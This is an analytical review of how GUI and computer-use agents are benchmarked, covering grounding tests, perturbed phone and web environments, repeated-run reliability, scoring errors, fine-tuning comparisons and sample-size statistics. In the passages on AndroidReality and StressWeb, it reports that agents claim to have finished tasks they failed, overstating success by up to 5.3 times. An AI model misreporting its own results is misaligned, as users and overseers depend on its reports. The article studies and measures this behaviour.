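A person would often bring a half-hidden button's window to the front before clicking the button. A test that allows one click on one screenshot counts that sensible step as a miss. *IGG*, a benchmark for interactive grounding, instead uses targets that an agent must first reveal, such as those off the screen or behind something else.

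### When the agent chooses what to click

In all the tests above, one element is the right answer. Appearance can matter more when a user leaves the choice to the agent, for instance by asking it to pick a hotel. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the look or position of one item on pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR. They tested 48 variants with four agents, running each variant 50 times, and measured how often the agent clicked that item.

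Brightly coloured backgrounds raised an item's share of clicks by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Larger items attracted more clicks, and items lower on the page attracted fewer. On the Booking page, UI-TARS chose the first hotel in 18% of trials, but never chose it when the researchers moved it to the middle of the list. Blurring the whole item, including its text, reduced clicks in nearly all settings.

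Yu and colleagues conclude that fonts and text colours generally have a minor effect. Yet the five variants on which UI-TARS clicked the target item most often were all font changes. It clicked the item in 40.9% of trials with 24-pixel text, compared with 25.6% for the original. Chance may have inflated these top results, since they are the highest of 48, but a conclusion about the average agent can still be wrong for a particular one.

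Wang and colleagues cite this study to support their view that irrelevant visual changes affect agents too much, but the two studies measure different things. An agent that picks a different hotel because that hotel's listing is orange hasn't missed its target, so a hit rate cannot detect the change. An agent could click the named button correctly in every test after a redesign and still favour whichever seller has the largest, brightest listing.

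## Whole tasks: changed conditions and causes of failure

In a whole task, an agent that misses a click can detect the error and retry, or continue as if the click had worked. The same weakness in grounding might therefore add a few steps to one agent's run and make another agent fail the task.

Some researchers break down whole-task results by changing the conditions and comparing success rates with and without the change. Others read through failed runs to work out what went wrong.

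### Interfering with a phone

*AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) changes the conditions in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks on an emulated Android phone, such as recording an audio clip and saving it. It keeps the tasks and the programs that check them, but adds a layer of software between the agent and the phone.

This layer can interfere in three places. State changes alter what the agent sees, for example by enlarging the text, switching to dark mode or turning the screen sideways. Transition changes put something unexpected between two steps, such as an advert, a permission request or a notification. Action changes affect how the phone carries out the agent's actions, for example by delaying or dropping a tap, or freezing the app.

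Each task gets one of 24 changes, the same one for every agent. The researchers tested eight open agents with 2 to 32 billion parameters and compared their success rates with and without the changes. The table gives the drops for four of the agents, in percentage points.

| Agent | Overall | State | Action | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 13.4 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 2.3 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 19.8 | 13.6 | 19.6 | 26.1 |
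| UI-TARS-7B | about 7 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 12.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | about 37 | 34.7 | 39.2 | 36.9 |

Six of the eight agents belong to the GUI-Owl family, and they lost between 13.4 and 24.6 points overall. Larger models did not avoid these losses. Under unchanged conditions, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B had the highest success rate of the six, 67.7%, but it also had the largest drop.

Liu, Da and colleagues conclude that state changes do the most harm and action changes the least. The 8B agent doesn't fit this pattern, since it lost least on state changes and most on interruptions.

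Such comparisons are fragile because the classes are small. The published percentages are consistent with 44 tasks with state changes, 28 with action changes and 44 with transition changes, so the result of one task shifts a class's score by 2.3 or 3.6 percentage points. The researchers also ran each task only once per condition.

Scores for individual changes are based on even fewer tasks. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B fell from 100% to 0% when a message notification appeared, but the scores for that change are consistent with a test of only five tasks. All six GUI-Owl agents lost at least 40 points on those tasks, so the notifications probably did lower their performance there. But the researchers highlighted this change because every agent did worse with it. Other changes gave mixed results, and the 8B agent did better in dark mode than in the normal theme.

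The UI-TARS drops have a different problem, because Liu, Da and colleagues took the scores on unchanged tasks, 33.0% and 64.2%, from the original UI-TARS paper instead of measuring them themselves. The two papers may have used different prompts or step limits, and any such difference would be counted in the drop. They also used the same overall score as the starting point for all three classes, although some classes contain harder tasks than others. GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, for example, succeeded on 54.5% of the state tasks and 31.8% of the transition tasks before any change.

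This affects the headline result, a drop of 13 to 36 points across all agents, because the 36-point figure comes from UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The class scores for UI-TARS-7B also imply a drop of only about 7 points, below that range. The GUI-Owl results are more reliable because the researchers ran those agents both with and without the changes.

### What goes wrong after an interruption

The agents differed most in how many points they lost to interruptions. GUI-Owl-1.5-2B lost 29.5 points, while the 4B version lost 2.3, or one of the 44 tasks. Liu, Da and colleagues suggest that the 4B agent had little to lose because its success rate was already low. But it completed about 14 tasks without interruptions and 13 with them, whereas the 8B agent lost more than two-fifths of its successes. The 4B agent may have handled the pop-ups better, or it may have been lucky.

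The researchers read through the failed runs and found four recurring errors:

- The agent repeats a bad tap. After the layout changes, it taps where the button isn't, sees no effect and taps the same point again, sometimes dozens of times.
- The agent doesn't notice a failed action. The phone ignores a tap, and the agent moves on to the next step of its plan. It may even report that it has finished.
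- The agent follows the distraction. GUI-Owl-32B was recording an audio clip when a security pop-up appeared. It opened the security settings and never returned to the recording, though it completed the same task without the pop-up.
- The agent loses its place. It closes the pop-up correctly but then resumes at the wrong step, starts again or stops.

They don't report how common each error was. They attribute the repeated taps to learned positions, but some of their display settings also shrink everything on the screen, and single-click tests suggested that target size was the likelier cause. The agent failed because it kept repeating the missed tap, whatever caused the first miss.

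To reduce these errors, the researchers made GUI-Owl-7B stop before each action and check for all four. If it found a problem, it took a few steps to recover before continuing. This cut the number of failed tasks from 60 to 50 with the changes to the phone, and from 44 to 35 without them. The gap between the two conditions barely moved, from 16 tasks to 15, so the checks seem to fix general weaknesses and do little for robustness in particular. The score under changed conditions alone would not have shown this.

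### When a website breaks the usual rules

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on websites, with more tasks and more capable models. An automated system built ten sites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, and people checked that they worked. Eight models attempted the same 149 tasks on an unchanged version of the sites and on each of six altered versions, so differences between tasks can't explain differences in results between versions.

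The scores measure the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a field correctly. The share of tasks completed could be much lower.

| Setting | Average of eight models (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 54.3 | 55.0 | 55.5 |
| Clutter and decoys in the page code | 49.8 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| Actions fail 35% of the time | 46.1 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
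| Elements resized, rotated or moved | 45.8 | 41.6 | 49.1 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| Double click needed, with a notice | 31.3 | 39.0 | 29.0 |
| Double click needed, without a notice | 26.2 | 28.9 | 23.4 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are half a point apart on the unchanged sites. GPT-5.2 leads by 7.5 points when the layout is distorted, and Opus leads by 10 points when a notice explains the new clicking rule. Someone who saw only the scores on unchanged sites would have no reason to prefer either model.

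The largest drop came from changing an interface convention. The agent had to double-click some buttons to activate them, because a single click only selected them. A notice explaining the rule raised the average by only five points, although Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gained about ten.

Many agents kept repeating the same action. Even on the unchanged sites, 58% of runs contained the same action twice in a row, and the share rose to 96% with the double-click rule. One agent repeated an action 92 times. Agents also reported success far more often than they achieved it, by a factor of up to 5.3.

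Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in all seven settings, so the changes didn't make the tasks impossible. But the agents already had difficulty on the unchanged sites, where the models averaged between 49 and 80 steps and the students needed about seven. The published prompt abbreviates the list of available actions, so it doesn't show whether agents had a double-click command. Without one, they might have identified the rule but been unable to follow it.

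The size of a performance drop also depends on how strongly the researchers apply each change. Bai and colleagues made 35% of actions fail, while AndroidReality's setting for dropped actions loses only 8%. This may be partly why action changes seemed to have a mild effect in AndroidReality.

The unannounced double-click rule lowered scores by about 28 points, and pop-ups lowered them by about 11. Pop-ups would therefore lower overall performance more if they were over two and a half times as common as the double-click rule, and on real websites they almost certainly are.

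### Running the same task again

An agent can succeed at a task and then fail at it the next time, even if nothing has changed. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured this on OSWorld, a benchmark of complete desktop tasks. They ran Agent S3, a system built around GPT-5, ten times on each task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but all ten times on only about 36%, so on about 42% of tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

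Their main measure is the chance that k runs of a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the researchers average this over all tasks. For instance, an agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten has a success rate of 80%, but the chance that two of those runs, picked at random, both succeeded is 28/45, or 62%.

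The next table covers three runs per task. In the third column of scores, two of the three runs had small cosmetic changes to the screen. In the last column, the researchers made the instructions clearer.

| Agent | Average success (%) | All three runs succeed (%) | With cosmetic changes (%) | With clearer instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 55.7 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 57.6 | 45.4 | 41.6 | 57.6 |
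| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 38.2 |

If GPT-5 had the same 57.6% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all three runs only 19% of the time. The actual figure of 45.4% shows that its success rate varies a lot between tasks. The agent nearly always completes some of them, and its inconsistency is concentrated in the rest.

These figures also give a rough baseline for the flip rate. For GPT-5, they imply that 12% to 24% of tasks would have different outcomes in two runs under identical conditions. It is therefore hard to tell which tasks a change broke from only one run before it and one after.

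Cosmetic changes lowered Claude's score by a statistically significant 5.5 points. GPT-5's score fell by 3.8 points, which was not significant, and Kimi's score hardly changed. Kimi was already inconsistent on unchanged screens, so the changes could not reduce its consistency as much.

Removing the randomness from a model's output raised the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Both models still succeeded on some runs of the same task and failed on others, perhaps because small differences in timing led to different screenshots.

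Clearer instructions made a bigger difference than cosmetic changes for all three agents in the table. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote these instructions by checking what each task's scoring program required and stating it explicitly. The share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. GPT-5 may have failed some tasks earlier because it interpreted the instructions reasonably but not in the way the scoring program required.

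### Failures that were not failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for such errors directly. They collected 150 runs that benchmarks had recorded as failures, 57 from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from four web benchmarks. Two AI models reviewed every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

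The benchmarks had wrongly scored 23 of the 150 failures, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these, the agent had done the task, but the scoring program rejected the result. In the other seven, the agent couldn't have succeeded because the task was broken. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. Five more runs were unclear.

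If 10.7% of an agent's recorded failures were really successes, as in this sample, correcting them would raise a reported success rate of 60% to about 64%. But Dong and colleagues didn't check any recorded successes, some of which may also be wrong, so the audit can't show whether benchmark scores are too low overall.

The error rate also depends on who judges. On the 104 runs that all four reviewers saw, the share that each called wrongly scored ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. These runs were harder to judge than average because they included every run on which the AI models disagreed.

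Scoring errors can distort per-axis comparisons as well as averages. If a scoring program rejects an unusual but valid solution, and a change to the screen makes agents more likely to use that solution, the drop in score will look like a loss of ability unless someone reads the runs.

### What caused the real failures

That left 122 real failures. The researchers assigned each to the earliest error that made the run fail.

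| Cause | Runs | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and feedback | 48 | 39.3 |
| – repeating an action that has no effect | 36 | 29.5 |
| – stopping too early | 8 | 6.6 |
| – missed or wrong check of the result | 4 | 3.3 |
| Planning | 43 | 35.2 |
| Execution | 17 | 13.9 |
| – grounding | 9 | 7.4 |
| – invalid commands or lost information | 8 | 6.6 |
| Other or unclear | 14 | 11.5 |

Planning errors included ignoring part of the instruction, looping through the same steps and relying on features that didn't exist. The most common single cause of failure was repeating an action that had no effect. In one run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

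Only nine of the 122 failures (7%) began with the agent choosing the wrong place or control. This is probably an underestimate, because the categories overlap. If an agent taps just outside a button and then taps the same point 20 more times, the first miss is a grounding error, but a reviewer may put the run under checking and feedback because the agent could have recovered. AndroidReality's repeated taps fit this description. If all 36 runs with repeated actions had begun with a missed click, grounding would have contributed to 45 failures, or 37%. The true share is probably between 7% and 37%, because the clicks on "ALL RESULTS" seem to have landed on the right button.

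The two AI models often disagreed about why an agent failed. Their agreement on causes was 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 on whether the agent had failed at all. Different reviewers could easily put planning and checking in the opposite order. Grounding ranks further behind, but the audit combines the causes from all five benchmarks, and the balance may differ between web and desktop agents.

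### Following the steps of a task

The audit covered only failed runs. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores every step of a run, whether or not the agent finishes the task. The benchmark has 305 desktop tasks divided into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task. One task is to prepare a quarterly business review, with subgoals such as creating a spreadsheet, adding a chart and copying the chart into a presentation. Most subgoals depend on earlier ones.

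People labelled each step of existing runs with the subgoal it was aimed at and whether it made progress. Researchers then used these labels to test AI judges. The best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the human labels 94.1% of the time on whether a subgoal was complete, close to the 95.6% for a second person. The model was much worse at recognising progress within a subgoal.

The table shows results for six models. The first four columns give the share of tasks on which the model completed every feasible subgoal. The last two give the share of clicks and keyboard actions that made progress.

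| Model | All tasks (%) | Less common apps (%) | Four or more apps (%) | Other Linux systems (%) | Subgoals completed (%) | Useful clicks (%) | Useful keyboard actions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4 | 82.1 | 81.7 | 60.8 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7 | 81.2 | 70.6 | 74.7 | 85.6 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
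| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8 | 76.1 | 70.6 | 78.5 | 93.1 | 86.9 | 73.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3 | 46.2 | 43.1 | 24.1 | 58.0 | 41.9 | 54.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9 | 40.2 | 30.3 | 10.1 | 52.5 | 39.0 | 78.2 |

The researchers compare Claude Opus 5's 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro with a score of 83.4% on OSWorld, but the two benchmarks measure different things. OSWorld uses a program to check the computer's final state. OSWorld-Pro uses an AI judge to check whether the agent completed each subgoal at some point, even if the agent later undid it. The tasks also differ, averaging 3.45 apps in OSWorld-Pro and 1.34 in OSWorld. The two scores may not come from the same model, since the researchers elsewhere credit the 83.4% only to "the top Opus model". The 7.7-point gap therefore can't show how many failures OSWorld misses. Measuring that would require scoring the same runs both ways.

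The comparisons within OSWorld-Pro are more useful. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 are less than a point apart overall, but on the same 79 tasks on unfamiliar Linux systems, Sonnet completed 48 (60.8%) and Opus completed 59 (74.7%). Sonnet offsets this gap by doing better than Opus on tasks that use four or more apps.

Models also differ in how they fail. GPT-5.6 Sol completed more subgoals than Opus 4.8 but fewer whole tasks. If all tasks had the same number of subgoals, Sol would have missed about a quarter of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, and Opus about 60%. A user willing to finish the work by hand might prefer Sol, while one who needs the whole task done might prefer Opus.

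The breakdown by action shows that clicking is MiniMax M3's main weakness. The model made progress with 78% of its keyboard actions but only 39% of its clicks, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues often saw it miss the control it was aiming for. By contrast, clicks were Sol's most useful type of action. These figures are less certain than the task scores because they depend on the judge's view of progress. A click can also hit its target and achieve nothing because the plan was wrong.

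### How much weight grounding deserves

Better grounding alone would not have helped the agents in Dong and colleagues' audit much. If an agent completed 60% of its tasks and its failures had the same mix of causes, removing every failure the audit attributes to grounding would raise its score by at most 2.4 points. If all the repeated actions also began with missed clicks, the limit would be 12 points. The gain could be larger for MiniMax M3.

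A low score on one grounding axis, such as relational instructions or small icons, is therefore not enough to predict how many tasks an agent will fail. The agent may rarely meet that condition, or may recover from the errors it causes. To learn which weakness to fix first, developers need whole-task runs that record the cause of each failure.

Grounding and checking can't be ranked separately, because each determines how much the other matters. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that its tasks take agents more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original OSWorld. Suppose a task needs 250 clicks, an agent misses 1% of them, and any uncorrected miss ruins the task. If the agent never notices a miss, it will fail 92% of the time. If it notices and corrects 95% of its misses, it will fail 12% of the time. If it instead halves its miss rate to 0.5% but does no checking, it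 will still fail 71% of the time.

This calculation assumes that misses are independent, which isn't true when an agent is weak along one axis. An agent that can't find "the button above 'Email'" may miss again on every retry, even if it notices each miss. It then has to try something else, such as reading the label or using the keyboard.

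## Judging training methods by per-axis scores

Developers who find a weakness often try to fix it by training the model further. An average score can mislead them about whether the training worked, because the model can improve on common instructions while getting worse at rarer ones.

### Three models in one line

The three models in GUI-Perturbed build on one another. UI-TARS-1.5-7B derives from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Salesforce trained GTA1-7B from UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The benchmark scores below are listed in *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025), and the last two columns show Wang and colleagues' results on unaltered pages.

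| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 (%) | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | OSWorld-G (%) | Direct (%) | Relational (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.8 | 27.6 | 31.4 | 86.9 | 45.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 89.7 | 42.0 | 52.8 | 91.0 | 35.0 |
| GTA1-7B | 92.4 | 50.1 | 55.1 | 92.8 | 65.8 |

Scores on all three standard benchmarks improve at each stage, but the relational hit rate falls by 10 points and then rises by 31. ByteDance's training raised the ScreenSpot-v2 score by 0.9 points but left the model missing about 39 more of the 390 relational targets. GTA1's gain of 2.7 points on ScreenSpot-v2 gives little indication of its 31-point relational gain.

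Wang and colleagues suspect that supervised training caused the drop, and they take GTA1's recovery as a sign that models learn spatial reasoning better through reinforcement learning.

### How the two methods work

In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives a screenshot, an instruction and the correct answer, and training makes that answer more likely. The answer is usually the exact centre of the target. Savarese and colleagues object that this penalises clicks slightly off centre, even though they would work.

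In reinforcement learning, the model tries several answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. GTA1 clicked eight times for each instruction. A click earned a reward r of 1 inside the target's box and 0 outside it. The training method, called GRPO, compares each reward with the average for the group:

$$A_n = \frac{r_n - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r̄ is the mean of the eight rewards and σ_r is their standard deviation. If two of the eight clicks hit, each hit gets a value of about +1.7 and each miss about −0.6. Training then makes the hits more likely and the misses less likely. If all eight hit or all eight miss, every click gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that item.

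### Why the cause is still unclear

The stages differ in more than the training method. ByteDance has not published the recipe for UI-TARS-1.5, so Wang and colleagues assumed it was trained like the earlier UI-TARS, mainly with supervised learning. But ByteDance Seed (2025) credits reinforcement learning with significantly improving UI-TARS-1.5, so we can't safely blame supervised training for the drop to 35.0%, even though that statement may refer to the larger version rather than the 7B one.

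GTA1 also trained on different data. One of its five sources was *UI-Vision* (2025), which includes 1,935 spatial questions, such as what is directly above the "Exit" button, generated from the nearest elements in four directions. GUI-Perturbed builds its relational instructions in much the same way. If GTA1's 70,000 training examples included some of these questions, practice on similar questions may explain part of its gain.

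The output format changed too, from UI-TARS's full action commands to bare coordinates.

Other evidence suggests that supervised training can work well with suitable data. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (Feizi, Nayak et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 700,000 desktop examples with direct, functional and spatial instructions, then applied reinforcement learning with 10,000 more. The model's average score over four benchmarks rose from 56.6% to 71.8% after supervised training, and only to 73.0% after reinforcement learning. This average excludes UI-Vision, which covers much of the same software as the training data. The averages don't show how performance on spatial instructions changed.

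Feizi and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning helped more after weaker supervised training. GTA1's large gain may therefore partly reflect how much room UI-TARS had to improve.

If each method is represented by only one model, a gap on one axis could also come from the training run rather than the method. Savarese and colleagues trained some versions of GTA1 to write out their reasoning before clicking. These did about as well overall as versions that clicked directly, but often succeeded on different items, which the researchers attributed to unstable training. Two runs of the same method might differ in the same way.

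Their results also show that the choice of benchmark can determine which method looks best. Rewarding only the click gave 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 92.4% on ScreenSpot-v2. Adding a reward for written reasoning lowered the ScreenSpot-Pro score to 46.9% but raised the ScreenSpot-v2 score to 93.2%.

### Training UI-TARS on altered pages

Wang and colleagues then tried to repair UI-TARS themselves, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. A model consists largely of big tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and learns a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

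$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so the correction needs 64,000 numbers. Wang and colleagues trained 0.042% of the model's parameters, or roughly three million.

Most of the training data came from the program that made the test pages, run on a separate part of Mind2Web. Some training sets had 6,500 examples each, with different mixtures of zoom, restyling and smaller text, and another had 24,935 examples with all three. A comparison set had 25,000 ordinary examples from the same five sources that GTA1 used.

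The table shows hit rates averaged over both kinds of instruction, with and without reasoning. The paper gives the rates on original pages, and the other columns follow from its counts of flipped outcomes.

| Training data | Original (%) | 70% zoom (%) | New theme and order (%) | Smaller text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 57.8 | 61.4 | 63.8 |
| 6,500, all three changes | 63.1 | 57.5 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
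| 6,500, restyled | 63.1 | 57.4 | 60.9 | 61.5 |
| 6,500, zoom and smaller text | 63.1 | 57.2 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| 25,000 ordinary examples, one pass | 62.9 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| 25,000 altered examples, one pass | 62.9 | 57.5 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| 25,000 altered examples, three passes | 61.4 | 55.6 | 58.9 | 60.0 |

Wang and colleagues say that training on altered pages degraded the model, but the runs with 6,500 examples are better described as having no clear effect on the original pages. They lowered the average there by 0.2 points, or about three of 1,560 outcomes. The untrained model's own average varies by more than that, from 63.0% to 63.3% in different parts of the paper.

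The run with three passes lost more, at 1.9 points. The researchers attribute this to the larger amount of data, but a single pass over what appears to be the same data lost only 0.4 points. Repeating the examples seems to have caused most of the loss.

They also report that training on altered examples hurt the model most on the kinds of change in those examples, while training on ordinary examples hurt it evenly across all kinds. The averages don't support this, since the two one-pass runs differ by at most 0.2 points in every column.

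Smaller text is the only condition in which all six trained models score at least two points below the untrained model. The average score on the original pages barely reflects this. However, all six comparisons use the same result for the untrained model, so one lucky run of that model could have produced the whole pattern.

### Where the damage was

The harm from the longest run did show up on the standard benchmark, where accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2's desktop items fell by about six points. Wang and colleagues argue that only the per-axis test could show where the harm occurred. At 70% zoom, the hit rate fell from 85.3% to 77.2% on direct instructions, and from 34.3% to 29.8% on relational instructions with reasoning.

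But the training also hurt the model on ordinary pages. Zooming out lowered its hit rate on direct instructions by 5.6 points before the training and by 5.9 points afterwards, so the hit rate on ordinary pages must have fallen almost as much as it did on zoomed ones. A developer who responded by adding more zoomed screenshots would have been addressing the wrong problem.

Despite the two drops, the average over all four combinations of instruction and reasoning fell by only 2.2 points at 70% zoom, so the model must have improved in at least one combination that the researchers don't mention. If the 8.1-point drop on direct instructions covers runs both with and without reasoning, the hit rate for relational instructions without reasoning rose by about 12 points.

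In that case, the training made the model worse at its strongest skill and better at its weakest one. Wang and colleagues are right that no mixture improved the average, but an average hides this kind of trade-off. Publishing all 16 scores for each trained model would show whether it occurred.

The run on ordinary examples started from the same model as GTA1 and used the same five sources, but its average stayed at about 63%, while GTA1 reached 79.3%. The spatial questions in UI-Vision are therefore unlikely to explain GTA1's gain by themselves. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because GTA1 used almost three times as many examples, excluded badly labelled ones, and apparently did not limit training to a small LoRA correction.

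### Making a blind zone and filling it

Both of these comparisons start with a weakness, and the explanation for it is a guess. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues instead deliberately created a weakness to test their suspicion that gaps in the training data cause blind zones.

They built a training set in which only the target's position changed, while the icon and wording stayed the same. They removed targets from some horizontal positions, some vertical positions, or a region defined by both, then trained two models and tested them across the whole screen. They then repeated the training with extra examples whose targets had been moved into the gap.

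| Model | Training data | Horizontal gap (%) | Vertical gap (%) | Gap in both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | With gap | 76.9 | 79.3 | 53.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | Gap filled | 91.3 | 89.5 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | With gap | 94.4 | 95.3 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gap filled | 97.3 | 97.9 | 94.1 |

The models coped fairly well with a gap in one direction. According to the researchers, this is because a model can work out an unfamiliar horizontal position from targets elsewhere on the screen, but struggles when a whole region is empty.

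The experiment shows that missing coverage can cause a weakness like a blind zone, but not that the zones in existing models arose this way, since most of their makers keep the training data private. This part of the study also has no comparison with extra examples placed at random, so some of the recovery may come from having more data.

### Aiming new examples at the weak areas

In the test on real data, Li, Sun and colleagues compared moving targets to random places with moving them into the model's blind zones. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on Click-100k, a set of about 101,000 grounding examples. For two further versions, one for each kind of placement, they added 23,392 examples made by cropping and padding existing screenshots.

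| Training | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.28 |
| Click-100k | 59.45 |
| Click-100k plus random positions | 60.38 ± 0.41 |
| Click-100k plus blind zones | 61.47 ± 0.29 |

The last two scores are averages of three runs. Aiming at blind zones scored higher than random placement in all three, by an average of 1.1 points, or about 17 of 1,581 items. Ordinary training on Click-100k added 9.2 points, more than eight times as much.

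A small gain is about what we would expect from the diagnosis, since the blind zone had lowered the model's score by only about 2.6 points. A developer with a limited budget might reasonably collect more good examples before worrying about their positions.

The overall score can't show whether the extra hits came from the blind zones. Li, Sun and colleagues map the repaired model for only one background and one icon, and the weak areas did shrink there. Comparing hit rates on ScreenSpot-Pro targets inside and outside the original zones after each kind of training would give stronger evidence. The repair would have worked as intended if targeted placement mainly raised the hit rate inside the zones, while random placement raised both rates equally.

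These results also count against Wang and colleagues' suspicion that rank-8 LoRA with supervised training was too limited to improve grounding. Li, Sun and colleagues used the same method and rank and gained about nine points from ordinary data. However, Li, Sun and colleagues had four times as many examples and started from a model with less specialised GUI training, and either could explain why the results differed.

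### When a diagnosis points to a repair

Developers can use a low score on one axis to locate a weakness, but training on more examples from that axis helps only if a lack of examples caused the weakness. In the experiment with gaps, a lack of examples was the cause by design. It may not be the cause for zoom, because training on zoomed pages didn't raise the hit rate, which was 57.8% before and 57.2% after. Sharper images may help more than extra training if models miss zoomed targets mainly because the targets are smaller.

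The 25,000 altered examples also matched the weakness poorly. Five of the eight versions of each page were restyled and only one was zoomed, although in the original tests restyling had done little net harm and zoom had done the most.

Some developers now collect data for particular skills. *GroundGUI* (2026) presents a training set of 633,000 descriptions that covers text recognition, visual matching, spatial understanding and refusal. Testing whether the spatial examples work would require training the model with and without them and comparing its scores on spatial instructions. It would also require checking the other skills, since the longest run on UI-TARS may have traded accuracy on direct instructions for gains on relational ones.

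## How many test items a per-axis claim needs

Splitting a benchmark leaves fewer items in each cell, so chance affects each score more. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's overall score of 42.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro comes from 1,581 items and has a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. Its score of 41.5% on office icons comes from only 53 items, so the margin is about 13 points. If the benchmark were split into twelve equal cells, each cell's margin would be about three and a half times as wide as the overall margin.

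### The smallest drop a test can detect

GUI-Perturbed reduces this cost by testing the same target before and after a change. If each pair counts as +1 for a hit lost, −1 for a hit gained and 0 otherwise, the average is the net change d, written as a fraction, and the average square is the flip rate f. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{f-d^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

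The approximation works when the net change is small. With 390 pairs and a flip rate of 15%, the standard error is about 2 points. A measured drop is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.8 points.

A true drop of 3.8 points would pass that test only about half the time, because chance lowers the measured drop as often as it raises it. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The true drop δ must then be at least

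$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{7.85\,f}{\delta^2}$$

For GUI-Perturbed this gives 5.5 points. Detecting a drop of 2 points would take about 2,900 pairs.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general version of this formula and recommends paired comparisons wherever possible. An unpaired comparison, with zoom tested on a separate set of 390 screens, would detect only drops of about 9 points or more at these models' average hit rate of 69%.

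The next table applies the formula to three benchmarks. The flip rate for ScreenSpot-Pro comes from the earlier test that added a border to each screenshot. The 30% for AndroidReality, the phone benchmark, is an assumption, since its results don't include flips. A drop of 25 points requires a flip rate of at least 25%.

| Test | Pairs | Flip rate (%) | Detectable drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
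| ScreenSpot-Pro, whole benchmark | 1,581 | 15 | 2.7 |
| GUI-Perturbed, one comparison | 390 | 15 | 5.5 |
| AndroidReality, all tasks | 116 | 30 | 14 |
| AndroidReality, state or transition changes | 44 | 30 | 23 |
| AndroidReality, action changes | 28 | 30 | 29 |

The average drop at 70% zoom was 5.2 points, which a test with 390 pairs would detect about three-quarters of the time. If every model had the same true drop, about nine of the 12 tests should have been significant, and nine were. The three non-significant results are therefore not evidence that a model copes well with zoom in those conditions.

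Running the model on each screen several times also helps, because it averages out random variation in the answers. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. Each further repeat helps less, since repeats don't add new screens.

### Showing that a change does no harm

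A robustness claim is usually a claim that an effect is small, which a non-significant test can't show. None of GUI-Perturbed's 12 tests of smaller text was significant. But a comparison with 390 pairs and a 15% flip rate that found no net change would still have a 95% confidence interval that included a drop of 3.8 points.

An equivalence test is more suitable. The evaluators decide in advance what range of changes is too small to matter, then check whether the interval lies entirely within that range. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method to look for changes in models' behaviour. It also compares two samples from the same model to check that the test finds no difference when there is none.

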